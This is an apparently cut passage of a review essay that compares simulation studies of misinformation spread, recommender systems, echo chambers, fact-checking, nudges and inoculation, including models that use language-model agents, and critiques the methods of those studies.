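Provenance rules make a platform show where an article came from so that users can check it. Strong rules do better than equally strong censorship because many users check independently and each expects the others to catch falsehoods. Weaker rules can lead to more sharing of misinformation than no policy. For example, if each user has a 3/16 chance of spotting misinformation, the platform can send an article through two users in a row before everyone else sees it. Later users know that two people have let it pass, so they share it unless they catch the falsehood themselves. On average, about 54% of users share a false article, compared with 50% under no policy and 41% if a regulator had removed 3/16 of misinformation.

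Performance targets cap misinformation as a proportion of what users share, and audits and fines enforce the cap. Tightening the cap helps until complying would lose the platform so much engagement that it prefers to break the rule and risk the fine. Targets stricter than that need better audits or larger fines.

The last option caps how much more likely links within a political group may be than links between groups. This stops the platform from building complete bubbles and limits the spread of unreliable articles. The proof covers only caps looser than a certain level, so it doesn't justify forcing platforms to mix everyone equally. The regulator has no reason to intervene for reliable articles because the platform connects everyone anyway.

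### How many critics does a network need?

Acemoglu and colleagues let anyone call out misinformation, but some models assign the task to a few dedicated users. In *Containing misinformation* (Jones, Pauls and Fu, 2024), two neighbours get 1 point each if they both share true news and 2 each if they both share false news, because false news tends to attract more reactions. Dedicated users, called sanctioners, always correct false posts, and anyone who shares false news loses 4 points on meeting one. Users then copy their neighbours, favouring the more successful ones.

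If everyone could meet everyone, true news would win once sanctioners made up 9% of the population. The threshold was about 20% on a network of tight clusters with a few long-distance ties, 24% on a grid and 28% on a network of about 405,000 Twitter users. Echo chambers caused the difference. Users in the middle of a false-news cluster get a payoff of 2 from each neighbour and never meet a sanctioner, so they keep sharing false news and support those at the edge. In the longest runs, such clusters lasted more than a million steps.

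Jones and colleagues say they chose the payoffs "fairly arbitrarily", but networks needed an extra 10–20% of the population as sanctioners across a wide range of payoff values. Users in the model don't remember how a neighbour treated them, so they can't play tit-for-tat. The model also has no recommender.

### Cooperation with recommended partners

*Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) adds a recommender, which these models lack. Agents cooperate or defect in a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network, and they tend to copy neighbours who earn more. An agent linked to a defector may also replace that link with one to a partner the recommender suggests. Carvalho uses cooperation to represent what is good for society in general, not the checking of news in particular.

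He used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, to train two kinds of recommender. His "aligned" recommender is rewarded for the number of cooperators at the end, and his engagement maximiser for the number of times agents ask for a new partner. The two goals conflict because agents want to replace only defectors, so a recommender gets more requests by supplying bad partners than by spreading cooperation.

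Carvalho found that engagement maximisers left few cooperators in populations of 10, 100 and 500. With 30 agents, however, the best engagement maximiser left about half the population cooperating, a high share compared with his simple recommendation rules. He didn't explain this exception. Matching cooperators with cooperators and defectors with defectors produced less cooperation than recommending partners at random. He suspects this is because segregated defectors have nobody to learn from, but he didn't test it.

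Carvalho then let recommenders compete in populations of 1,000 agents, who could copy a more successful neighbour's choice of recommender. He couldn't train recommenders at this size, so he replaced the aligned recommender with a simple rule that recommended random cooperators, and the engagement maximiser with one that recommended anyone at random. Agents with no recommender replaced a dropped partner with one of that partner's contacts.

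| Population at the start | Cooperators at the end |
|---|---|
| No recommender | 0% |
| Engagement stand-in only | 6% |
| Aligned stand-in only | 52% |
| 90% no recommender, 10% engagement stand-in | 0% |
| 90% no recommender, 10% aligned stand-in | 36% |
| 90% engagement stand-in, 10% aligned stand-in | 47% |

The aligned stand-in spread to more than half of the population even when 90% of agents started with its rival. The engagement stand-in failed to spread among agents without a recommender. These results support Carvalho's view that competition can help, but random suggestions are a weak stand-in for a system built to hold attention. He adds that a real platform might treat users well until it dominates and then exploit them.

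Replacing partners can help cooperation in Carvalho's model because agents drop only defectors, so losing a partner is a punishment. In the worked example, replacing partners destroys checking because the recommender breaks up good and bad partnerships alike. A platform that wanted to encourage checking would therefore do better to make careless accounts easy to leave than to reshuffle everyone's feed.

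### Will users accept the algorithm?

An evolutionary game tracks which strategies spread through a population, usually by assuming that a strategy becomes more common when its payoff is above average. *Generation Mechanism of “Information Cocoons” of Network Users* (2023) uses one to model platforms that either use or abandon recommendation algorithms and users who either accept or resist them. "Information cocoon" is Sunstein's term for a situation in which people hear only about topics that interest and please them.

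When users accept recommendations, a platform does better using an algorithm if it costs less than the combined value of extra usage, user data and avoided losses. When a platform uses an algorithm, users do better accepting it if the harm, such as addiction or fatigue, is smaller than the benefit plus the annoyance and loss of privacy that come with resisting. If the platform's cost and the users' harm are both too high, platforms abandon algorithms and users resist them. In the simulations, platforms abandoned the algorithm at costs of 18 and 20 but used it at 3 and 4, and users resisted at harms of 14 and 16 but accepted at 3 and 7.

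The paper concludes that cocoons are inevitable wherever platforms use recommendation, but the model assumes this. It has no variable for the content users see, so it can't distinguish a narrow feed from a varied one. Platforms in the model also don't always end up using algorithms. When both costs are low, there are two stable outcomes, one in which platforms use algorithms and users accept them and another in which platforms give them up and users resist. The outcome depends on how many platforms and users start on each side.

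### Two language models compete for an audience

*Competing LLM Agents in a Non-Cooperative Game of Opinion Polarisation* (Qasmi, Naseem and Nasim, 2025) describes a game between two language-model agents. One spreads a conspiracy theory and loses followers if its messages are too extreme. The other debunks the theory, and stronger messages use up more of its limited budget. A third model rates how persuasive each message is. Both agents see how many followers the latest messages won or lost, so the game is repeated, but neither agent uses tit-for-tat or a similar strategy.

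The audience consists of 50 simple agents who influence one another only if the difference between their opinions is within a confidence bound. At the start, 40% reject the theory, 20% believe it and the rest are neutral. The table shows the results after 100 rounds, with polarisation measured by the variance of opinions.

| Confidence bound | Reject the theory | Believe it | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
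| 0.3 | 40% | 25% | about 40% |
| 0.7 | 45% | 35% | about 70% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 38% | about 80% |

Qasmi and colleagues call the bound "confirmation bias" and conclude that more bias means more polarisation. But agents with a wider bound listen to more people, so they are less biased in the usual sense. In Deffuant's and Hegselmann and Krause's models, a wider bound leads to agreement. The results probably differ because Qasmi and colleagues' update formula, as printed, moves an agent away from a neighbour within the bound instead of towards it. If the simulation followed that formula, a wider bound would have meant more agents pushing each other apart.

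In another test with the bound at 0.9, the debunker sent unusually strong messages for the first 20 rounds. Support for its side peaked at 52%, two points higher than with the ordinary strategy, which is a difference of one agent in a population of 50. Polarisation rose sharply during those 20 rounds before easing, and the debunker used up its budget so quickly that Qasmi and colleagues ended these runs after 50 rounds. The ratings that determined each message's strength were also unreliable, since two judges scoring the same messages often disagreed.

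## How does false information spread in these models, and what slows it?

Most simulations of false news leave out the payoffs of the sharing games and model a claim as an infection that passes between contacts. They differ in how many contacts it takes to infect an agent, which determines whether an echo chamber helps or hinders the spread.

In a simple contagion, such as measles, one contact is enough for transmission. In a complex contagion, an agent adopts something only after several of its neighbours have. Suppose two groups of friends have a single tie between them. A rumour that people repeat after hearing it once can cross that tie, but a claim that people accept only after hearing it from two friends can't, because nobody in the second group has two friends in the first.

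People in a close group have many friends in common, so anyone who hears a claim from one friend will soon hear it from another. These repeats don't help a simple contagion spread, because they mostly reach people who already have it, but a complex contagion depends on them. Clustering therefore slows simple contagions and can speed up complex ones that start inside the cluster.

### A story that starts in an echo chamber

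Törnberg (2018), in *Echo chambers and viral misinformation*, simulated a complex contagion that begins in an echo chamber. Each run has five steps.

1. The program joins 100 agents at random, with 8 ties each on average, and marks 20 of them as the cluster.
2. It removes a share of the ties between the cluster and the other 80 agents and replaces them with ties inside the cluster. This share is the network polarisation.
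3. It activates one random member of the cluster and all of that member's neighbours.
4. Any agent becomes active if the share of its neighbours who are active exceeds its threshold.
5. When nothing changes any more, the run counts as global spread if more than half of all agents are active.

The cluster holds only a fifth of the agents, so reaching every agent in it is not enough for global spread. Törnberg ran each setting 1,000 times, with a new network each time, and recorded the proportion of runs that ended in global spread.

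An agent with 8 neighbours and a threshold of 0.27 needs three active neighbours to become active, because two are only 0.25 of the total. At a threshold of 0.24, two are enough. The number of neighbours varies because ties are random, so about 45% of agents need no more than two active neighbours at 0.27, and about 59% at 0.24. Small changes in how convincing a claim is can therefore determine whether it dies out or reaches most of the network, and Törnberg's curves change abruptly with the threshold.

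At a threshold of 0.27, a network without a cluster had a 65% chance of global spread. Adding a cluster with a network polarisation of 0.6 raised the chance to more than 85%, although the cluster's members were no easier to convince than anyone else. The cluster had little effect below a polarisation of 0.4, and spread fell quickly above 0.7.

The effect peaks because the claim needs enough ties inside the cluster to spread there and enough ties outside to leave it. Without a cluster, each of the 20 agents has on average 1.5 ties to the other 19 and 6.5 to the rest of the network. At a polarisation of 0.6, each has about 9.3 ties inside the cluster and 2.6 outside. The claim then spreads easily through the cluster, and about 11 of the 80 outsiders still have at least two contacts there. At 0.85, only about 2 outsiders do, so the claim stays inside the cluster. Törnberg found that, in successful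 runs, the cluster became active in the first few steps, while activation outside it peaked around the sixth or seventh.

Part of the increase may come from how the runs begin. When the program moves a tie into the cluster, both ends belong to members, so at 0.6 each member has about 12 ties instead of 8. Activating one member and its neighbours then starts the run with about 13 active agents instead of 9.

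Törnberg next lowered the threshold of the cluster's members, so that they accepted the claim more readily. He calls this opinion polarisation, although the threshold measures readiness to accept one claim rather than distance between opinions. If the threshold drops from 0.27 to 0.07, a single active neighbour can convince any agent with up to 14 neighbours, so the claim spreads inside the cluster as a simple contagion. As a control, he gave the lower threshold to the same number of agents scattered at random.

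Lower thresholds increased the effect of clustering when the easily convinced agents were in the cluster, but made almost no difference to it when they were scattered. The two features of an echo chamber, clustering and low thresholds, therefore strengthen each other's effect, up to a point. A group that is very easy to convince needs few internal ties to agree, so in this model the groups that spread a claim furthest are convinced of it but still well connected to everyone else.

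The pattern also appeared when Törnberg generated 7,400 networks from retweets between politicians in several countries. Spread peaked at a network polarisation of about 0.55 to 0.6. These are small networks of professional partisans, so they are weak evidence about ordinary users. The model's rules are also the same for true and false claims, so an accurate health warning that suited a close-knit group would spread in the same way.

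### Four kinds of recommender

Agents in Törnberg's model hear only from their contacts, whereas *Agent-Based Exploration of Recommendation Systems in Misinformation Propagation* (Jakobsen, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2025) adds a recommender to a network of 180 ordinary users, 14 bots and 6 influencers. Influencers have about 20 times as many followers as ordinary users, and bots readily share false posts. The simulation starts with 400 posts, a tenth of them false, and runs for 600 steps. In each step, every user gets 10 recommendations.

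An agent counts as infected once it engages with a single false post, so this is a simple contagion. An infected agent can recover after 40 steps. Whether an agent shares a post depends on how well the topic matches its interests, how naive the agent is, and how much engagement the post has. A false post starts with an engagement score of 1.5 and a true one with 1.0, and both scores decay over time. A false post therefore takes about four steps to fall to the level of a new true one.

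Jakobsen and colleagues compared popularity ranking, random choice, content-based filtering and two versions of collaborative filtering. Content-based filtering picks posts on topics the user likes. User-based collaborative filtering shows what similar users engaged with, and item-based collaborative filtering shows posts similar to those the user engaged with before, judged by who engaged with them. The table gives averages over five runs. A positive excess means that false posts made up a larger share of what the recommender showed than of all posts.

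| Recommender | Infected agents | Excess of false posts | False posts recommended per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content-based | 26.3% | -0.012 | 11.1 |
| Item-based collaborative | 26.7% | -0.018 | 10.6 |
| User-based collaborative | 39.8% | 0.007 | 12.0 |
| Random | 40.5% | 0.002 | 12.0 |
| Popularity | 47.6% | 0.058 | 13.6 |

In Jakobsen and colleagues' model, popularity ranking was worst for misinformation because it promotes whatever already has engagement. This result follows partly from their assumption that false posts start with a higher score. *Ranking for engagement*, by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model in which giving more weight to likes and reshares amplifies misinformation.

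The good performance of two similarity-based recommenders is harder to reconcile with the earlier models, where showing people similar content deepened divisions. Jakobsen and colleagues also note that Pathak and colleagues had found that both kinds of collaborative filtering recommended more misinformation. Jakobsen's team suggests that item-based filtering learns to separate good content from bad as it collects more data. User-based filtering did no better than chance, probably because it groups naive users together and recommends what others in the group clicked.

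This model conflicts with the earlier ones partly because of how it defines "similar". As in Hu and colleagues' simulation, posts are similar if they share a topic, so a false post has no special appeal to people on one side. Many false stories in real life favour one party. If false stories in the model were similar in that way, a recommender that matches content would show more of them to a user who clicked on one. Topic matching also ignores the engagement score, which gives false posts their main advantage in this model.

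The infection rate may also hide a filter bubble, because it counts infected agents and not how many false posts each one saw. Item-based filtering recommended only 12% fewer false posts than random choice, yet a third fewer agents became infected. That would happen if the recommender kept showing false posts to the same few people, who would then be more deeply misinformed. Jakobsen and colleagues don't report how exposure was distributed, so this is only a possibility. They also chose the proportions of bots, influencers and false posts by their own judgement, and the network never changes.

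### Fact-checking by users and by a central checker

*Comparing models of online misinformation distribution* (Liew, Tian and Li, 2024) found that only 14% of the 28 models it surveyed included any countermeasure. *MOSAIC* (Liu, Le and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent simulation that does include countermeasures. Its language-model agents read, like, share and comment on news posts. It starts with 50 agents and runs for 40 steps, and a tenth of the posts are false stories from the database of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation.

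Liu and colleagues compared no moderation with three kinds of fact-checking. In the community version, modelled on X's Community Notes, agents can attach notes to misleading posts and rate each other's notes. In the third-party version, a separate language model reviews five posts per step, starting with those with the most engagement or complaints, and removes any it considers false with at least 90% confidence. The hybrid version combines both and lowers the required confidence to 70% for posts with community notes. Each agent decides whether to write notes or heed them, so there is no preset compliance rate.

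They ran the experiment with three language models and concluded that all three kinds of fact-checking suppress misinformation and increase engagement with true posts. Their counts support the claim about true posts better than the claim about misinformation. The table gives the total number of likes, shares and comments on false posts, with their percentage of all engagement in brackets.

| Fact-checking | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
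|---|---|---|---|
| None | 149 (2.3%) | 12 (3.4%) | 38 (3.3%) |
| Community | 125 (1.3%) | 35 (3.0%) | 0 (0%) |
| Third-party | 736 (4.8%) | 374 (5.1%) | 349 (2.5%) |
| Hybrid | 395 (2.9%) | 249 (3.4%) | 12 (0.1%) |

Third-party checking increased engagement with false posts with all three models, because agents became far more active overall. Only community checking lowered the false posts' share of engagement with every model. The hybrid lowered that share a lot with Claude, but did not change it with GPT-4o and increased it slightly with DeepSeek.

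The accuracy of the checks varied just as much. Community notes identified 45% to 50% of false posts. The third-party checker in the GPT-4o run found 64% of them, but nearly four in five of the posts it flagged as false were true. When it could search the web and review ten posts per step, it found 90%, and about half of the posts it flagged were false. In the Claude run it caught no false posts, yet engagement with true posts was 12 times as high as without moderation. The extra engagement can't have come from successful checks, but it may have come from the prompts telling agents in moderated runs to watch for false content.

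Among the language-model agents, false news didn't spread faster than true news even without moderation, whereas on human networks it usually does. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to safety training, which makes language models reluctant to pass on doubtful claims. An intervention that works on these agents may have less effect on people who enjoy a sensational story.

### Removing, slowing and suspending

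Remedies look more effective in a model fitted to real posts. Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, used about 10 million tweets from 454 bursts of false or misleading claims around the 2020 US election. Unlike most simulations in this field, theirs has no network, because Twitter's ranking hid the real pattern of who saw what. It predicts the number of posts $y_t$ in each five-minute interval:

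$$E[y_t] = \exp(\alpha + \beta v_{t-1}), \qquad v_t = \delta e^{-\lambda t}\, v_{t-1} + x_{t-1}$$

Here $v_t$ is virality, the attention a topic is getting. Virality grows with $x_{t-1}$, the logarithm of the combined follower count of everyone who posted in the previous interval, and fades at a rate set by $\delta$ and $\lambda$. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimated the parameters separately for each burst.

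They treat resharing as a simple contagion. This can be consistent with Törnberg's model, because someone can retweet a post after seeing it once but may need to hear a story from several friends before believing it. Engagement on Twitter also rises almost in proportion to follower numbers, as in a simple contagion. Their model therefore describes how far posts travel, while Törnberg's is closer to describing how people come to believe them.

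The table shows the estimated fall in total posts about the false claims, along with how far each remedy reaches.

| Remedy | Assumed reach | Fewer posts |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all posts after 30 minutes | Every burst | 94% |
| Remove all posts after 4 hours | Every burst | 56% |
| Cut virality by 10% after 4 hours | Every burst | 45% |
| Nudge that cuts sharing by 5% | All users | 15% |
| Nudge that cuts sharing by 10% | All users | 26% |
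| Nudge that cuts sharing by 20% | All users | 40% |
| Ban verified accounts after three false claims | Every offence | 13% |

Removal looks strongest because the estimate assumes a platform can detect and check every false claim in time. If moderators caught a random fifth of the bursts, even removal within half an hour would cut posts by only about 19%.

The 10% cut in virality, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues call a circuit breaker, reduces posts by much more than 10% because virality is in the model's exponent. If $\alpha$ is 0 and $\beta v$ is 5, the model predicts 148 posts in the next five minutes, and with virality 10% lower it predicts 90. The model uses the logarithm of the follower count, so taking a tenth off the contribution of a million followers is like shrinking the audience to about 250,000. A 10% nudge removes a tenth of the followers, which changes the logarithm by less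 than 1%. A platform that showed a topic to 10% fewer people would get a result closer to the nudge's.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues base the nudges on experiments in which reminders about accuracy improved people's ability to tell true from false by 10% to 20%. They consider effects far above 20% unlikely. A nudge can represent either everybody sharing a little less or a small part of the population no longer sharing at all, and the two are equivalent in the model.

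If belief is a complex contagion, meaning that agents adopt a claim only after seeing it from several friends, a nudge might do more than these figures suggest. Suppose an agent needs to see a claim from three friends, exactly three have it, and a nudge makes each one 10% less likely to post. The chance that all three post falls to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, of what it was, so the nudge blocks 27% of such conversions. It would block 10% if the agent needed only one friend and exactly one had the claim. The nudge would make little difference to an agent with ten convinced friends.

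To study account suspension, the team also looked at 1,504 accounts that had disappeared from Twitter by late January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol. They report that removing these accounts would have cut posts by 30%, but that figure is outside their credible interval of 10.2% to 22.7%. A three-strikes rule for all accounts above a given follower count had a pronounced effect only when the threshold was as low as about 10,000, which would mean banning tens of thousands of users.

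Bak-Coleman and colleagues mainly recommend combining weak measures. Their modest package applies circuit breakers to 5% of content after two hours, and moderators remove a fifth of that content after four hours. It also includes a 10% nudge, existing bans, and a three-strikes rule for verified accounts and those with more than 100,000 followers. This package cut posts by 53%. A stricter version, with a 20% nudge, circuit breakers on 10% of content and faster responses, cut them by 63%.

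Most of this reduction comes from the nudge and the bans. Multiplying the separate effects of the 10% nudge, the past bans and three strikes for verified accounts gives a reduction of 47% to 55%, depending on whether the past bans achieved 17% or 30%. The package therefore works about as well as we would expect if the measures acted independently. Combining them is useful to a platform that can't make any single measure strong, but the result isn't evidence that they reinforce each other.

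The model predicted 10.8 million posts in total, close to the 10.4 million observed. This comparison tests how posts spread without the new measures, and nobody has tested the measures themselves at this scale. Reducing the number of posts may also not reduce false beliefs. *STUDY* (2026), from the trade outlet AdNews, reports on a field experiment that cut exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% without measurably changing beliefs.

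Friction, which is similar to a nudge, is a pause, a prompt or a short quiz that a platform adds before a user can reshare a post. *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* (2023) models it as a probability $f$ that an agent who tries to share a post doesn't share it. In one version, the prompt can also teach agents to choose later posts by quality instead of by how engaging they are.

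A prompt that blocks true and false posts equally reduces resharing but doesn't change the proportion that is false. If 30 of 100 attempted reshares are false and friction blocks 10% of them at random, 27 false and 63 true ones remain, so the false share is still 30%. Quality can improve only if users learn from the prompt or if, when they stop to think, they abandon false posts more readily than true ones. A trial should therefore measure the false share as well as the number of reshares, because the number can fall whether or not quality improves.

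### Warning people in advance

Nudges and friction act when someone is about to share, whereas inoculation, or prebunking, warns people earlier by teaching them to recognise manipulative techniques such as fake experts or inflammatory language. *Psychological inoculation can reduce susceptibility to misinformation in large rational agent networks* (Pilditch, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2022) tests this on 1,000 agents much like the Bayesian ones in Madsen's echo chamber model. Some runs include a biased broadcaster that pushes the agents' beliefs towards 0.75 when the truth is 0.5.

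Each message carries cues of manipulation, and training that warns an agent about them raises its sensitivity to them by 0.3, a figure based on experiments with people. Either 60% of agents receive the training at the start, or 20% receive it on each of three occasions, five rounds apart. Each trained agent also has roughly a 5% chance per round of passing the training on to all its contacts.

Training gives agents modest protection in each encounter. Under the model's rejection rule, an agent with a medium sensitivity of 0.2 rejects about 2% of messages with this broadcaster's typical level of cues, and a newly trained agent rejects about 14%. The effect starts to wear off after two rounds. The main text gives a decay of 0.075 per round and the technical appendix gives 0.15, so without a refresher the effect disappears after about six or four rounds, respectively.

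Training everyone early still reduced the biased broadcaster's influence more than staggered training did, although both led to similar sensitivity in the end. Agents form most of their beliefs in the first few rounds and then stop searching, so a later warning reaches them after they have made up their minds. Truthful broadcasts met the same obstacle in the earlier model. Early training rarely made agents reject true messages by mistake, but it didn't change how quickly they became confident.

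Pilditch and colleagues admit that reaching 60% of a population is probably optimistic. Their assumption about the size of the effect is better supported. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 42 studies, found that inoculation lowered belief in false items by 0.36 standard deviations and slightly raised belief in true ones. But inoculation did not significantly reduce people's intention to share false items. In the simulation, an agent that spots manipulation never passes the message on, so the model assumes a reduction in sharing that the meta-analysis did not find.

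It is also unclear whether people apply inoculation training when nobody is testing them. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) examined whether training on emotional manipulation carries over to a feed, and found that its effect was limited. Warnings may therefore protect people's beliefs better than they limit the spread of false information.

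### When ranking changes what people post

All these simulations fix the supply of false content in some way. Törnberg follows one claim, Liu and colleagues add false stories at a set rate, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues replay past bursts. In Jakobsen's model, users write new posts, but each type of user has a fixed probability of posting something false.

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking also changes what people post. When a feed rewards certain messages, people learn what spreads and gradually post more of it. This changes the pool of posts for everyone, including people whose own feed is in chronological order. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand users can't detect this effect, because its treatment and control groups draw on the same pool.

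A simple calculation, which is not from Clementson's commentary, shows how much this could matter. Suppose 10% of posts are false and ranking gives each of them 1.5 times the reach of a true one. If the supply of false posts is fixed, they get 14% of all views in every round. If posters copy whatever got views, 14% of the next round's posts are false, and the false share of views climbs each round, reaching 46% after five. Reducing the advantage from 1.5 to 1.2 would keep it to 22%. Real posters have reputations and convictions and won't copy success this mechanically, but a small change in ranking could still have a much larger effect over the years than a fixed-supply model predicts.

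Clementson's article is a commentary and does not estimate the effect. The closest model is by Stewart and colleagues, in which a misinformation outlet adjusts its output to readers' engagement. A fuller model would have to let posters learn from a ranked feed while readers change their contacts, and would need data on how quickly real accounts adapt.

In *Modeling Misinformation as a Commons Problem*, Malhotra (2026) treats trust as a slowly changing shared resource, like a common pasture. When attention shifts to unreliable content, trust erodes, and credible information becomes harder to process and correct. Whether the simulated society recovers depends mostly on how fast trust is repaired compared with how fast it is damaged. Whether disagreement hardens into separate clusters depends instead on how strongly agents prefer similar contacts and how readily they replace dissimilar ones.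 A platform could therefore reduce false information without making its users less divided.

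## Do simulations with language-model agents give the same answers?

In most of the models described so far, a formula turns what an agent sees into its next opinion. In simulations with language-model agents, a large language model replaces the formula. The simulation program prompts the language model with a short description of a user, the user's current opinion in words and a post, and the language model generates what the user thinks after reading the post. *User Behavior Simulation with Large Language Model based Agents* (2023) used such agents to study information cocoons, Liu and colleagues used them to study fact-checking in their MOSAIC simulation, and Larooij and Törnberg used them to test six changes to platforms.

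The main gain from using language-model agents is that they can respond to a post's tone and argument. In a bounded-confidence model, two posts expressing an opinion of 0.6 have the same effect on a reader whose opinion is -0.2, even if one post is polite and the other insulting.

Simulations with language-model agents need more computing than those with formulas. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues (2026), in *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks*, needed roughly 92,000 model calls for a main comparison of 50 runs with 100 agents. Zhao and colleagues, who used formulas, simulated almost 37,000 runs with 500 agents. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), which used a larger language model, a single round took about an hour.

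Researchers also have less control over language-model agents. Koley and Digrajkar kept to fixed rules partly because changing one instruction in a prompt can alter other behaviour unpredictably. Language models have leanings from their training that the researcher didn't choose.

### Link and content recommendation compared

Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues wanted to know whether link recommendation and content recommendation have different effects when both pick users in the same way. Their 100 agents have five contacts each on average and discuss remote work. Each agent holds one of 11 opinions, from "as strongly against as you can be" (-1) to the equivalent in favour (+1), and has a level of stubbornness, also described in words. A run lasts 200 steps:

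1. The program picks one agent, favouring the more active ones, and the language model writes a post that expresses its opinion.
2. The post goes to all the agent's contacts and, with content recommendation, to four other agents.
3. For each reader, the language model chooses one of the 11 opinions, given the reader's current opinion and stubbornness, the post, and whether the author is a contact.

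Link recommendation adds 200 ties before the run starts and does not change the network during the run. Either way, a post reaches about nine readers instead of five.

The researchers chose whom to recommend in two ways. The first scores two users by the number of contacts they share, divided by the number of contacts either has. Two users with five contacts each, two of them shared, score 2/8, or 0.25. The second uses a random walk through the network that starts at a user, moves more often between people with similar opinions, and regularly returns to the start. Users whom the walk visits often get high scores, so the scores depend on both ties and opinions.

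Without recommendations, polarisation, measured by the variance of opinions, averaged 0.64 at the end of ten runs. Recommendations raised it by a statistically significant amount in all four conditions, from 0.05 (links recommended based on shared contacts) to 0.12 (content recommended based on ties and opinions). The method for setting the starting opinions implies an initial variance of roughly 0.15, so the agents' reactions to their ordinary contacts increased polarisation several times as much as the recommender did.

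Part of the increase comes simply from reading more posts. When the researchers stopped each run with recommendations once agents had received as many posts as in the run without them, after 113 steps on average, the gaps shrank:

| Recommendation | Polarisation | Mean distance from neutral | Reinforcing interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.80 | 89 |
| Links, by shared contacts | 0.68 | 0.85 | 116 |
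| Links, by ties and opinions | 0.69 | 0.86 | 128 |
| Content, by shared contacts | 0.68 | 0.85 | 97 |
| Content, by ties and opinions | 0.72 | 0.87 | 105 |

An interaction is reinforcing when a reader on the author's side of neutral moves further out on that side. The largest gap in polarisation fell from 0.12 to 0.08, but the table's averages vary by about 0.15 from run to run, and the researchers give no significance test for this comparison. The comparison is still closer to real life, where a recommended post usually replaces another in a feed that people read for a limited time.

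Recommending links and recommending content had similar effects, which is a little surprising, since new ties last and recommended readers change with every post. No agent drops a contact or declines a recommended tie, so the model leaves out the unfollowing that made networks segregate in the earlier simulations. Very large numbers of recommendations sometimes led to less polarisation than moderate numbers, probably because they brought in readers who disagreed. Recommendations also raised polarisation on a network of five tight communities, by 0.07 to 0.14, and in most tests with other topics and language models. The other topics were online study, public transport and online shopping, which are less divisive than abortion or immigration.

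### How the agents change their minds

Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues also tested single reactions. In one test, an author with an opinion of 0.6 addressed readers at -0.2, -0.4 and -0.6, using either a neutral post in favour of remote work or the same post plus a sentence dismissing anyone who disagreed. Readers moved 0.23 towards the author on average after the neutral post but only 0.06 after the hostile one, and the share who moved towards the author fell from 53% to 27%. None of the three basic update rules could produce this difference, because the author's opinion was the same in both versions.

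In a second test, they ran every combination of author's opinion, reader's opinion and stubbornness ten times with each of three language models. Readers were most likely to change their opinion when the author's opinion was 0.4 to 0.6 away from theirs. When the two opinions were at opposite ends of the scale, the chance fell to between 8% and 24%, depending on the model. This looks like a confidence bound without a sharp cutoff.

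Some reactions resembled repulsive influence. After reading a post from the opposite side, 27% of DeepSeek agents, 31% of GPT-4.1-mini agents and 40% of GPT-4o-mini agents moved further towards their own side. Even posts from a more moderate author on the agent's own side made 18% to 23% of agents more extreme.

The models also had their own biases. DeepSeek's readers moved 0.029 against remote work per post on average, and GPT-4.1-mini's moved 0.022 in favour. An agent receives about 18 posts in a run with recommendations, so a steady drift of 0.029 per post would move it by about half a point. In practice, the drift would slow as agents neared the end of the scale, but a researcher could still mistake it for social influence.

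The researchers also argue that formulas miss the effect of network structure. They placed 20 agents at -1 and 20 at +1, kept the chance of a tie between the two camps constant and varied the chance of a tie within each camp. With language-model agents, polarisation changed differently over time in each of the three networks. Averaging would lead to consensus in all three, the Friedkin-Johnsen rule predicts the same final polarisation on average, and under bounded confidence the camps would ignore each other.

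This contrast is weaker than it sounds. Under averaging, ties within camps also affect how fast opinions converge. About 30% of an agent's contacts would be opponents in the sparsest network, compared with 4% in the densest, so the two camps would take much longer to agree in the densest network. The researchers also used only one network for each density, so part of the difference may come from which agents happened to be connected.

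### Narrow feeds on a short-video platform

*SimTok* (Sukiennik, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a filter bubble in the topics users see, without modelling opinions or a social network. Each of its 20 agents has an age, a gender, a city type, a phone price to indicate income, and some interests. In each round, a recommender offers an agent five videos from a collection of more than 4,000 real videos, and the agent watches, likes, comments on, saves, skips or dislikes each one. The recommender then retrains on these reactions. Agents read a video's title, tag and categories but never see the video.

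The variety of videos fell sharply in the first few rounds. It partly recovered among agents given a motive for using the app, such as entertainment or escapism, but stayed low among agents given a personality profile instead. Users were generally less satisfied when variety was low.

Sukiennik and colleagues also count a user as being in a filter bubble if the user sees fewer categories than the median user, so the count is a poor guide to how narrow feeds are overall. If all 20 users went from five categories to two, none would be below the median and the count would be zero. Their measure of variety, the entropy of the categories a user watches, doesn't have this problem.

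The study tested two ways to make feeds more varied. The first changed how much weight the recommender gave to each reaction. Variety rose most, with satisfaction still high, when saving a video counted more than commenting, commenting more than liking, and skips and dislikes counted against it. Giving passive watching the most weight produced the least variety, although users were very satisfied. The second changed how many of a new user's first videos matched their stated interests. Variety was highest when all of them did, but satisfaction fell. Variety was also higher when none or a quarter matched than with the default of half. It is hard to see why moving away from the default in either direction would increase variety, and with 20 agents this could be chance.

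Later simulations change parts of this design. *PersonaAct* (2026) criticises the coarse text profiles in *SimTok* and builds its simulated users from richer data than text alone. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested generative recommenders, which produce suggestions much as a language model produces text, in a feedback loop with users simulated by language models. It concluded that cocoons depend on a recommender's capacity and how it encodes items, as well as on its accuracy. Unicoon, a 2026 simulation of information cocoons by Wei, Tu and Wang, restores the network of contacts between agents. According to Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues, posts reach its agents through both their contacts and a recommender, and the contacts change as agents interact.

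### How much of the result comes from the prompt?

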